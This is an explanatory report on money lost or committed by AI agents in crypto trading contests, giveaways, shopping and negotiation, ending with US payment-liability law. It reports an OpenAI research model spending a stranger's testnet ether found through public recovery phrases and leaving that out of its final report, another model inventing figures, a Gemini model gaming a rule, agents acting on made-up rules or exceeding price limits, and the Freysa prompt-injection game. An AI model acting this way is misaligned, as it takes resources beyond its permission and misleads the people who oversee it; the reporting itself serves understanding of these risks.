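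The agent's own statements do little to explain the transfer. According to CryptoRank, it blamed its inability to do real arithmetic without hallucinating. It also posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", which matches neither the 4 SOL in the request nor the $300 purchase.

Pash at first suspected prompt injection but later ruled it out. Treasure David may well have made up the story in his message to get money from the agent. But he asked for 4 SOL, not the agent's LOBSTAR, and the agent was already looking for beggars to reward. Manipulation might explain why the agent decided to give him about $300, but not why it sent the other tokens. CryptoRank reports that when he kept talking to the agent after the transfer, it refused to buy a newly launched memecoin.

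Some X users thought the episode was a publicity stunt. The agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded LOBSTAR, and the story brought in traders. Godbole quotes one user who pointed out that the recipient had moved his $40,000 to another wallet that already held $50,000. This is weak evidence, because many crypto traders use more than one wallet. CryptoRank also raises the suspicion that the agent was following a human script, but neither Godbole nor CryptoRank reports a payment or message connecting Pash with the recipient.

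The giveaway seems more likely to have been an accident than a stunt. Pash describes an ordinary software failure in detail and admits to an oversight that is embarrassing for someone who builds agents for a living. However, the evidence against a stunt is mostly his word, and a stunt would have cost little because the agent had got the tokens for free.

### Who lost, and what happened to the agent

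None of the $50,000 that Pash put in went to treasure David, except perhaps the $300 or so that the agent spent on extra tokens. The rest of the gift had come from strangers, although Pash's headline figure suggests that he lost nine times what he put in. Selling the tokens instead of giving them away would probably have raised about $40,000 in a quick sale and more in a slow one.

The publicity more than made up for that. SolanaFloor reports that about $42 million of the token was traded within 24 hours, and the wallet kept receiving the fees. By the end of the day, according to Pash, the wallet held over $300,000, six times its opening balance. CryptoRank puts the figure at $324,000 but adds that the agent was also receiving new memecoins, so some of this may have been paper value.

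Treasure David's $40,000 came from the traders who bought his tokens, and anyone else who sold during his sale got a worse price because of it. Traders who bought during the rally paid fees to the agent's wallet and risked a later fall in price. As with GOAT, the principal therefore ended up better off while traders carried the risk. A commenter on Pash's retrospective complained that he was creating another playbook for crypto scams.

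Pash left the agent running, and it spent the rest of the day giving strangers tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for thirty minutes without a phone, and paying them $500 each. These payments were larger than the gift it had meant to send treasure David. It disqualified three people for faking their evidence with AI-generated images and pictures from Google. Pash doesn't mention any new limit on transfers in the retrospective. The latest reports on the wallet are from late February 2026. Pash was still on OpenAI's Codex team in late April, according to AI Directory, citing WIRED.

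## Which crypto losses came from permitted trades, and which from outsiders?

The six language models in the first season of Alpha Arena lost a combined $17,702 of the $60,000 that the research firm Nof1 had given them, all on trades that the rules allowed. Outsiders took money from two other crypto agents, Freysa and AIXBT. In November 2024 a player talked Freysa into releasing about $47,000, and in March 2025 an intruder got into AIXBT's control panel and moved about $100,000. These two kinds of loss raise different questions of responsibility. Lobstar Wilde's loss fits neither category, because its maker allowed the gift but the agent got the amount wrong.

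### Six models with $10,000 each

Alpha Arena's first season ended on 3 November 2025 after 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Each model traded with real money on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, without human intervention. It could bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Dogecoin, through perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date whose value follows the price of a coin. A trader who expects the price to rise goes long, and one who expects it to fall goes short.

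Every two to three minutes, Nof1 sent each model the same instructions, along with recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account. The models got no news and no history of their earlier decisions. They could open, hold or close a position, but could not change its size once it was open. For each trade, the model chose the size and leverage and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also had to set one price for taking profits and another for cutting losses.

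The models' only goal was to maximise profit. Nof1 showed them their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, to discourage reckless bets. This is probably why AI World described the aim as risk-adjusted returns.

ForkLog took the final balances from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Asianet Newsable, citing the South China Morning Post, reports matching returns for the two models that made money.

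| Model | Final balance | Return | Habits Nof1 saw in trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | Largest positions, highest confidence, tightest exit limits |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Loose exit limits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely went short |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Most trades; often abandoned its exit plan early |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Usually the fewest trades, held the longest |
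| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Lowest confidence; went short often |

### How leverage turns a small fall into a large loss

Leverage lets a trader hold a position much larger than the money put up as security, which is called the margin. Nof1 let the models choose their own leverage, and its description of the rules mentions no upper limit. In a sample trade that Nof1 published, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage:

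0.62 × $108,026 ≈ $66,976 (position)

$66,976 ÷ 20 ≈ $3,349 (margin)

Claude's account was worth $10,259 at the time, and this position was about 6.5 times that. A 1% fall in the price of bitcoin would have cost $670, or 6.5% of the account.

If losses use up too much of the margin, the exchange closes the position by force, which traders call liquidation. Here that would have happened at $103,972, only 3.8% below the purchase price:

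0.62 × ($108,026 − $103,972) ≈ $2,513

Claude would have lost about a quarter of its account. If it had spent the same $3,349 on bitcoin without leverage, the same fall would have cost it $126.

Claude had planned to get out earlier, if Bitcoin fell just 1.5% to $106,361. That would have limited the loss to about $1,030, roughly 10% of the account. Five such losses in a row would shrink an account by 41%, close to what Claude lost over the season. On this trade, however, Bitcoin rose 2.8% within 16 hours, the position closed automatically at Claude's target price, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees.

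Leverage also multiplies fees, because an exchange charges them on the full position. At an assumed fee of 0.05% each way, opening and closing this position would cost $67. Fifty such trades would use up about a third of a $10,000 stake even if prices never moved.

### What lay behind the largest losses

In Nof1's early trial runs, the models traded too often for tiny gains and lost their money to fees. Nof1 then rewrote the instructions to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions. It also introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's confidence.

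The last change looks like a mistake. Nof1 reports that the models' confidence scores appeared unrelated to how well they traded, so the instructions may have encouraged larger bets without improving them. The instructions are therefore partly to blame for the size of the losses.

It is harder to explain why one model lost more than another. Nof1's observations come mostly from trial runs before the season and don't consistently match the results. Qwen took the largest positions and won, which suggests that large positions magnified both gains and losses. Gemini and Grok were at opposite extremes of trading frequency, yet both lost about half their money. Azhang later said in Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* that language models tend to mistime trades, get position sizes wrong and trade too often.

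During development, Nof1 also found that agents made reading and arithmetic errors in carrying out their mandates. Several models read a list of prices in the wrong order even though the instructions stated the order. A smaller Qwen model miscalculated its profit target, detected the inconsistency, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

In one test, a Gemini model came closer to disobeying. Nof1 temporarily barred it from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model made a nominal change to its trading plan and then went back to holding, which followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

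The season's losses came from the kind of trades Nof1 had asked the models to make. Nof1 chose the market and offered the leverage, and it wrote during the season that it did not expect any of the models to do well. It knowingly accepted the risk and bore the losses. No developer had promised Nof1 that its model could trade, whereas OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before buying.

### Later seasons and larger fleets

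A later round of Alpha Arena moved from crypto to US technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four two-week contests, one of which involved high leverage. Together they lost roughly $107,000 of $320,000, according to Business Standard. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result. It made 158 trades in a contest where Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. ForkLog reported a 12% return for Grok across the four contests. In late November 2026, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* still described Alpha Arena as a two-season experiment.

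In a much larger trial, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, users of DX Terminal Pro deposited their own ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in 3,505 vaults. A Qwen-based agent traded 12 memecoins for each vault. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that users could write a strategy and adjust five sliders, such as risk preference and trading activity, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. The software limited the size of each trade, and the agents could not withdraw funds, so an outsider who manipulated an agent might have caused a bad trade but could not have made it send the money away.

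*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports that 16.2% of the vaults made a profit and that the median return was 0.492 times the stake, a loss of about half. Users still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, which could be because the larger vaults did better or left more of their money untraded. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even on buying and selling it (1 ÷ 0.977² ≈ 1.048).

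A trade that looks reasonable for one agent can also be a bad one when hundreds of agents with the same model and instructions make it together and push up the price. On 1 March, 1,544 of the vaults bought the same token within an hour.

Some of these agents followed rules that nobody had given them. In tests before the launch, 57% of sell decisions cited invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Rewording the instructions reduced this to 3%, but fabrications still affected 13.3% of trades early in the live run and 6.1% three weeks later. A user may therefore have permitted a trade that the agent made for a reason the user never gave.

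The same company ran a second fleet from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices. The agents' median leverage was five times in both calm and turbulent markets. Liquidation ended only 205 of 6,400 positions, but those accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Most of the liquidations involved agents whose users had chosen to chase price trends at the highest trading frequency, so the agents were carrying out a dangerous mandate. One agent did exceed its mandate by opening 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had already disappeared from its settings. It was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

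All these figures come from the company that built both platforms, although a company trying to impress customers would hardly choose to publish them.

The largest crypto losses connected with trading agents may have little to do with the agents' trades. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain and found that people who bought the projects' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million, while the agents' own treasuries held more than $30 million in unrealized gains. Many projects offered no clear evidence that an agent was trading by itself. As with Truth Terminal's memecoin, the buyers were betting on an agent's popularity.

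### What 17 days can show about skill

On 27 October, a week before the first season ended, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. DeepSeek then lost nearly all of its gain. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage, and found that it matched the best model's profit at that point in about 10% of cases. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so well is:

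1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The real contestants traded the same coins at the same time, so their results weren't independent and the true figure may be lower. Still, a spectacular midseason winner was not very surprising. Ross found that the final results also looked no better than random trading. The season is therefore weak evidence that Qwen trades better than GPT-5, even though Qwen ended with about three times as much money.

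Repeated runs indicate how much luck matters. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade stocks in replays of past markets, without leverage. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. Alpha Arena ran each model once and with leverage, so luck could have moved its results much further. Barton and colleagues found that shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

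Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine models designed strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the strategies beat an equal investment in every share when the researchers tested them on 2024 data. Wang found no statistically significant sign of stock-picking skill in 91 runs. For the median run, movements in the market and in styles of share, such as growth stocks, accounted for 78% of the return. Neither study involved live trading, but researchers can repeat a test on past data, unlike a live contest.

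Nof1 never claimed that Alpha Arena had identified the best trader. It called the sample too small and the period too short, and it was also studying how the models handled risk. A short contest can still reveal bad habits, how quickly an account can shrink, and whether a model misreads its instructions, which is a fault even when the trades make money.

Wang's replays suggest that explicit limits work better than relying on a model's judgement. An instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut one model's share of money in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six paired runs. When a model follows a rule this reliably, whoever leaves the rule out bears more of the responsibility for what happens without it.

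### Freysa, an agent that people paid to persuade

Developers launched the AI agent Freysa on 22 November 2024 as a public game. Players paid to send the agent messages, and anyone who persuaded it to release the prize pool could keep the money. The developers had instructed the agent never to release the pool, and they published the instructions and the code. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, described the game as effectively a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive.

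The first messages cost around $10, and the price rose with each one. Someone had won by 29 November, when The Block published *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports a pool of $47,316.05 after 482 attempts by 195 players, and a price of $449.22 for the final message. Willison gives about $45,000 for the pool and $444.36 for the final message. The figures probably differ because the sums were in ether, and its dollar price kept changing.

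The winner, known as p0pular.eth, misled the agent about what its payment function was for. A post on Freysa's X account confirmed the agent's defeat.

The money came mainly from the other players. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of each fee went into the pool and 30% to the developers. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* gives an opening pool of $3,000. Ignoring changes in the price of ether, that implies:

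($47,316 − $3,000) ÷ 0.70 ≈ $63,300 in fees

$63,300 × 0.30 ≈ $19,000 for the developers

The developers therefore probably made a profit even though their agent failed.

An outsider got Freysa to break its instruction, but the developers had invited people to try, and the winner took the prize under the rules of the game. The journalists who talked Anthropic's shopkeeper into giving away its stock had a similar invitation. If someone used the same trick on an agent that managed a customer's savings, the agent would fail in the same way, but the person who tricked it would have no claim to the money. The customer could also ask why the operator had let strangers send messages to an agent that could empty the account.

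### The AIXBT theft

In March 2025, an outsider gained access to the dashboard that controls the AIXBT bot and took ether worth about $100,000. This account comes from HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, a short Thai news summary that cites neither a blockchain transaction nor a statement from the operator. The sum is therefore approximate, and it remains unclear whether the model produced the transfer or the intruder bypassed it.

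HeadTopics discusses the theft together with Freysa as an example of the risks of prompt injection, but the two cases differ. Freysa read messages from strangers by design, and the model misjudged one of them. AIXBT's intruder got into a part of the system that strangers should not have been able to reach. Better judgement by the model might not have prevented that loss, because even a model that is good at spotting suspicious messages from the public may obey a command from its operator's panel, where legitimate commands come from.

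The thief is primarily responsible, followed by the people who secured the panel and decided how much anyone with access to it could move. Calling the theft an AI mistake draws attention away from both.

### Telling a bad trade from a captured agent

A blockchain doesn't record motives, so an investigator also needs to know what the agent read before it acted and who sent that information. Nof1 showed the public the data each model received, and outsiders could check the trades in Hyperliquid's records. For every decision, Barton and colleagues kept a record linking the user's settings to the agent's reasoning and the final transaction. They used these records to find an agent trading on a deleted strategy, which might otherwise have looked like tampering.

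An odd or unsupported trade does not by itself suggest an attack. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, audited 13 models trading in China's share market in real time and found at least one gap in 73% of 1,070 trading points. The most common gap was that the available evidence did not support the decision. An owner who suspects theft after such a trade needs login records as well as the agent's explanation.

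## What have agents spent or promised without approval in 2026?

In four cases from 2026, an agent promised or spent something that nobody had approved. The largest sum was a speaking fee of about $30,000, which the agent only promised. The others were a keyboard deal worth $10, about $100 in charges for running a model, and an undisclosed amount of test cryptocurrency with no market value. These cases exclude the Alpha Arena losses because Nof1 had allowed those trades.

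| Agent | Mandate | Access | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasklet agent | Get a speaking opportunity in Davos | Messages in its user's name | Accepted a fee of 24,000 Swiss francs | Unclear whether he paid |
| Muse | Handle the sale of a keyboard | Standing permission to message buyers | Agreed to $10, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup | The buyer left without the keyboard |
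| Cass, built on OpenClaw | Buy 50 paper clips | A credit card and a paid model account | Kept trying to get past a website's anti-bot checks | No paper clips; over $100 in model fees |
| OpenAI research model | Update a crypto trading prototype on a test network | No funded wallet, but an internet connection | Paid a fee from a stranger's wallet | Task done; the spending missing from its report |

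### A speaking fee agreed overnight

Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent found him a slot in Davos while he slept. It negotiated in his name and agreed to a fee of 24,000 Swiss francs without authority, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, which dates the original New York Times report to March. CBS News gives the fee as $30,000, which is the same amount at an exchange rate of $1.25 to the franc.

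Heyneman's instructions to the agent are the least certain part of the case, because neither outlet quotes them. "Without authority" could mean that he told the agent not to agree to any fee and it broke that instruction. It could also mean that he never mentioned money, perhaps because he expected an invitation without a fee, and the agent went ahead because nothing in its instructions ruled one out.

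The agent ran on Tasklet, a service that businesses use to automate routine tasks. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. For example, a user might write both "do whatever it takes to get me on a stage in Davos" and "check with me about anything important". If an organiser offers a slot for 24,000 francs overnight and wants an answer by breakfast, the agent may lose the slot by waiting for approval, but accepting would skip the check. The user hasn't said which instruction matters more, so the outcome depends on the model. Adding "never agree to a fee, even if we lose the slot" would settle the conflict.

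Lee's explanation is plausible, but CBS News reports it as a general point, not a finding about Heyneman's prompt. It also puts the fault on the customer rather than Lee's product. People often write vague or contradictory instructions, so a service that can commit its user to a five-figure sum should probably stop whenever someone names a price.

Lee called agents "fundamentally hard to trust" and said that his company does not recommend using them for shopping. But a user who follows that advice could still end up with a bill. Heyneman had not asked his agent to shop, and his request became a purchase only when the other side wanted a fee.

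The agent accepted the fee by message, without needing a card. A promise like this can cost more than a purchase because it has no credit limit, whereas a card payment normally can't exceed the available credit. A $30,000 card charge might well have failed for someone who could not afford it. When Anthropic's shopkeeper offered illegal wages and an illegal onion contract, colleagues happened to read the messages and object, but Heyneman was asleep and couldn't object to the fee.

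The acceptance may or may not have bound him, depending on the exact messages and on how the law treats an agent's authority. Neither outlet reports whether he paid, withdrew or disputed the deal, so the $30,000 is a promised amount, not a confirmed loss.

### A keyboard deal on Facebook Marketplace

Matt Robb's case is better documented because he posted screenshots and later reviewed the activity records with Meta. Robb, who lives in Toronto, had listed a Logitech keyboard for $15 (presumably Canadian) and let Muse handle enquiries. He says Muse agreed to sell it for $10 (Daily Pakistan, 2026).

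Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* reconstructs the rest of the evening from the screenshots. Muse told the buyer where to collect the keyboard, and the buyer said he would try to come between 8 and 10 p.m. He arrived at about 9:15, sent several messages, and left at 9:38 without the keyboard. Robb was out, but Muse had sent the buyer an automated "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, according to the Los Angeles Times. The buyer left a negative rating.

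No money or keyboard changed hands, so the Business Today headline that Muse finalised a sale is an overstatement. If the sale had gone through, Robb would have received $5 less than his asking price. The more serious harm was the disclosure of his home address, which he could not undo.

Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. But according to records described in the Czech site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026), during setup he had chosen "Allow Always" over one-time permission for Muse to message buyers. Muse could then send replies from a template without asking again. The template included the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself.

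The agent had Robb's permission to send the address, although he misunderstood how far that permission reached. It is harder to judge whether the permission also covered agreeing to a price. Permission to send messages is technically enough to accept an offer, because an acceptance on Marketplace is just another message. But most people would probably assume, as Robb did, that answering questions and closing a deal are separate steps.

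David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Singleton may well be right that Muse stayed within its settings, but he didn't address Robb's complaint that those settings allowed more than Robb had understood. Meta seems to accept part of this complaint, since Robb says the company intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

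Meta's approval rules also protect buyers better than sellers. In November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) promised that Muse would need the user's approval for every purchase, but users can let it do other tasks without asking. If the same rule applied in September, Muse would have needed Robb's approval to buy a keyboard for $10 but not to sell his own for too little. Meta also describes a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. That check would probably not have stopped the messages to the buyer, because Robb's permission covered them.

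When Meta launched Muse, its executives worried that people who had to approve every small action would start approving requests by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They wanted Muse to ask before sensitive actions but carry out lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorised. This is sensible as long as the software can tell the two apart. A permission that covers all Marketplace messages doesn't separate "yes, it's still available" from "yes, I'll take $10", although only the second accepts a price.

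Muse also apparently offered to accept $100 less than Robb's minimum for another item, which could have lost him far more than the $5 at stake on the keyboard. A misunderstanding about permissions can't explain this error, because Muse contradicted an explicit limit. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta acknowledged the error but did not comment further.

Muse's mistake also affected the buyer, who made a wasted trip and waited more than 20 minutes. He could not reliably tell from the chat whether Robb or software had written each message. Robb has suggested that Meta label automated replies "Sent By Muse", which might prompt a buyer to ask for the owner's confirmation before setting out. The two men eventually cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

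### Paper clips and model fees

Heyneman's and Robb's agents made promises to other people. An agent can also cost its principal money without dealing successfully with anyone, because most agents run on models whose providers charge by use.

The British mathematician Hannah Fry built an agent with an engineer and Brendan Maginnis, the chief executive of the software company Sourcery AI. They used OpenClaw, which also ran Lobstar Wilde, and gave the agent a real credit card. It chose the name Cass.

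Fry's team asked Cass to buy 50 paper clips. Cass found a good offer but ran into a website's bot protection and never completed the purchase, according to *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку* on the Ukrainian site Highload. De Boer's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* identifies the obstacle as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Highload puts the model fees for the attempt at more than $100. AI Moment Podcast puts them at about $100 and adds that the agent was trying to save 50p on a bulk order, so the fees were well over a hundred times the possible saving.

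Fry gave a larger figure in her closing words, which Claw Times quotes as saying that Cass "spent hundreds of dollars on paper clips". Cass bought no paper clips, so this wording is loose at best, and Fry may have meant the cost of the whole experiment. The figure of about $100 is better supported, though all the accounts are based on the same film.

Model companies charge by the token, a short piece of text unrelated to crypto tokens. Long tasks get expensive because the model does not retain earlier steps, so the agent's software has to resend the conversation so far, including old web pages and failed attempts, each time it requests the next action.

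An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the model company charges $5 for every million tokens the model reads. After 100 steps, the model has read:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100,000 tokens

10.1 × $5 = $50.50

After 200 steps, the total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40,200,000 tokens

40.2 × $5 = $201

Doubling the number of steps has roughly quadrupled the bill, but growth is often slower because many companies charge less for text the model has recently processed, and software such as OpenClaw replaces old messages with summaries. Even so, when an agent keeps trying a page it can't get past, every attempt adds to the bill.

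A confirmation step before payment would not have prevented these fees. Cass never completed an order, so Fry had no purchase to approve, but each failed attempt added to the bill. A low credit card limit might not have helped either, because model fees are usually charged to a separate account. The mandate to buy 50 paper clips set no limit on the cost of trying. An employer would not want an assistant to spend a day on paper clips, but the assistant's wages would at least build up at a known rate.

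Other OpenClaw users have reported similar bills. James Stanley lost $60 of prepaid Anthropic credit in about 12 hours of light use, and he was asleep for most of that time. At $5 an hour, an agent running continuously for 30 days would cost $3,600. Stanley was glad he hadn't given it more credit, and the prepaid balance seems to have limited his loss.

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes a Claude bill of over $400 for one week. The bill was high partly because every new OpenClaw session starts with a large amount of text about the agent's memories, personality and tools, which the user pays for before the agent has done anything. Some of that money bought useful work, so the bill was not entirely a loss. Individual users' accounts like this one don't indicate what a typical user pays.

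How users pay for an agent also affects what its actions cost them. According to Hugging Face, Anthropic bans people from running OpenClaw on its flat-rate subscription, so they pay for each token. Geoffrey Fowler's Operator came with a fixed subscription, so its aimless clicking on Instacart added nothing to his bill beyond the egg order.

Cass later created a second risk of model fees by posting its passwords and API keys on a public website. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Fry's team had told Cass not to share anything confidential with a man called George. Fry then joined a group chat from another phone number, pretended to be George, and threatened that Cass's memory would be erased unless it revealed everything it knew. Cass posted the passwords and keys after this threat. Notebookcheck warns that attackers who steal API keys from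 OpenClaw can use models heavily at the owner's expense. None of the accounts of Fry's experiment reports that anyone did this with Cass's keys.

In another task, Cass sent a complaint about a pothole and signed it with both its own name and Fry's real name, which Fry had not expected. The complaint cost nothing, but the recipient could not tell whether Fry had read it, and the same signature on an order or a booking could have looked like her agreement to pay.

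### A payment from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, during internal training, an OpenAI research model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent funds that belonged neither to the company nor to any user. OpenAI published an account of the incident on its Alignment Research Blog on 15 October, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*.

The OpenAI model's task was to update a prototype for crypto trading on Sepolia, a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The model could deploy smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, if it found no suitable ones already there. Deploying a contract on Sepolia requires a fee in test ether. OpenAI had not provided a wallet containing test ether and "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently", as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test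 Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

The model first tried and failed to get free test ether, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. It then turned to recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which software calculates a wallet's secret keys. Developers often use well-known phrases for test accounts to save time, but anyone who knows the phrase can calculate the same keys.

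The model wrote a script that generated accounts from such phrases and checked the balances of 362 addresses. It found one with enough test ether and signed the transaction with that account's key, charging the fee to a stranger's wallet.

The model's recorded reasoning includes the question "But using public known key/funds ethically?", followed by the conclusion that the money was effectively abandoned and that Sepolia ether was worthless anyway. OpenAI criticized the model for relying on its own estimate of the harm instead of the account holder's permission.

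The model was right that test ether has no market value, so the wallet's owner lost no money. But the tokens were still useful. The model took them because it couldn't get any for free, and the owner might have the same difficulty replacing them. OpenAI redacted the amount, so outsiders can't tell how much the model left in the wallet.

In the other cases, the principal had given the agent more access than the task required. OpenAI had given this model no money, but the model was able to reach someone else's with only an internet connection and phrases that anyone can look up. The wording of the mandate also matters less here than in Davos, because OpenAI could have let the model spend the company's own funds but had no right to let it spend a stranger's.

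The evidence does not establish that the model would have taken real ether on Ethereum's main network, a view relayed by the Free Press Journal. The model's justification rested partly on the tokens being worthless, which would not be true of real ether. But it also rested on the keys being public and the funds abandoned, and a model could apply the same reasoning to a careless owner's real wallet. A test with tokens of small value would be more informative than speculation.

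OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 13 weeks after it happened. It has since added safeguards against live internet access in such training tasks, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). Engadget reports that its monitoring now alerts security staff if a model gets online. Neither measure would change how a model reasons about money it can access.

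### What the agents reported afterwards

The OpenAI model correctly reported at the end that it had completed the task, but it left out that it had found a funded account through a public recovery phrase and spent from it. Someone who read only the final message would have known that the contracts were running but not who had paid for them.

Engadget says the agent hid what it had done, but the evidence for deliberate concealment is thin. The reasoning Protos quotes contains no plan to keep the payment secret, and a closing message always leaves out some steps. Still, the payment was the step the model had raised an ethical question about, so it was an obvious one to mention. Whatever the reason for the omission, OpenAI could not rely on the closing message to learn that its model had used someone else's funds.

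OpenAI's records of the model's reasoning contained the missing information, but the company found it only after expanding its monitoring in September. According to The Free Press Journal, another OpenAI model accessed a service with an exposed API key that nobody had authorised it to use, and it invented numbers when it failed to obtain the real ones. The false figures would have misled anyone who relied on the result.

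Muse's report to Robb was more candid, but it came too late to be useful. Muse told him when the buyer had come and gone, and admitted that its message claiming he was there had made things worse. According to SMARTmania, Muse had apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before explaining anything to Robb. Business Today adds that it offered to complete the sale on another day, so it was already trying to arrange a second appointment by the time Robb heard about the first. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

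An agent can also report spending promptly but get the amount wrong. Operator gave Fowler a total that was $11.75 too low, and the card company's alert and the itemised bill showed the correct figure. Robb could check the Marketplace chat, and Stanley could check his remaining credit. These records come from the payment company, the marketplace or the model provider, not the agent.

The owner of the Sepolia wallet has no similar warning. The blockchain recorded the payment, but OpenAI redacted the amount and the wallet's address, and nobody has identified the owner. The owner may never learn that an AI model used the wallet unless they check their old test account.

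## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

In the United States, the customer probably pays, at least if they gave the agent the card or password. Federal rules protect people from "unauthorised" charges, but regulators wrote them with thieves, relatives and colleagues in mind. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report from November 2026, says that no court or regulator has yet tested whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has authorised. Several large US banks have nevertheless addressed the question in their terms, in their own favour.

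Payment law determines whether the bank has to refund the money, and contract law separately determines whether the shop was entitled to it.

### What counts as unauthorised

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card charge is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Actual authority covers what the cardholder told the person they could do, and implied authority covers whatever the task requires. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder has led the seller to believe the person may do.

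Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit. Apparent authority does not make a transfer authorised, which helps the customer. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access, including a username and password.

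The official commentary on both regulations covers the case where a customer gives a relative a card to make purchases and the relative spends more than the customer allowed. The customer is liable for all of the relative's spending until they notify the bank that the relative no longer has permission to use the card.

This distinction can greatly change how much the customer owes. Suppose a thief buys a $900 laptop with a lost debit card. The customer pays at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days of discovering it, and normally no more than $500 if they take longer. If the laptop was bought by a cousin who had borrowed the card for groceries, the customer would owe the whole $900.

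An AI agent is more like the cousin than the thief, but the rules refer to a "person" and an agent is software. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the payment, or that the company running the agent is the person who received access. The customer would pay under either argument. The customer's best reply is that no person chose this payment, a situation the rules do not describe.

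### A $31.43 charge on a credit card

Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator only to find cheap eggs, so it had no actual authority to buy them. It probably had no implied authority either, because a price search does not require placing an order. The bank would have to rely on apparent authority.

A US federal appeals court decided a similar dispute between humans in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company had given a pilot a fuel card for its own flights, and he also used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. The court held the company liable. The fuel sellers could not have known about the restriction, just as Instacart could not have known that Fowler wanted only a price.

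The comparison isn't perfect, because apparent authority normally requires the seller to believe that one party is acting for another. The fuel sellers knew the pilot was acting for someone else, but Instacart saw Fowler's account and saved card, and presumably thought the customer was Fowler himself. A court would probably avoid this problem by treating Operator's click as Fowler's own, because Fowler had logged Operator in and Instacart had done nothing wrong.

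If a court found the charge unauthorised, Regulation Z's general $50 cap on liability would not help Fowler, because the charge was only $31.43. But the regulation's commentary rules out any liability for the cardholder when someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* adds that the card networks have their own "zero liability" rules for unauthorised charges, subject to conditions.

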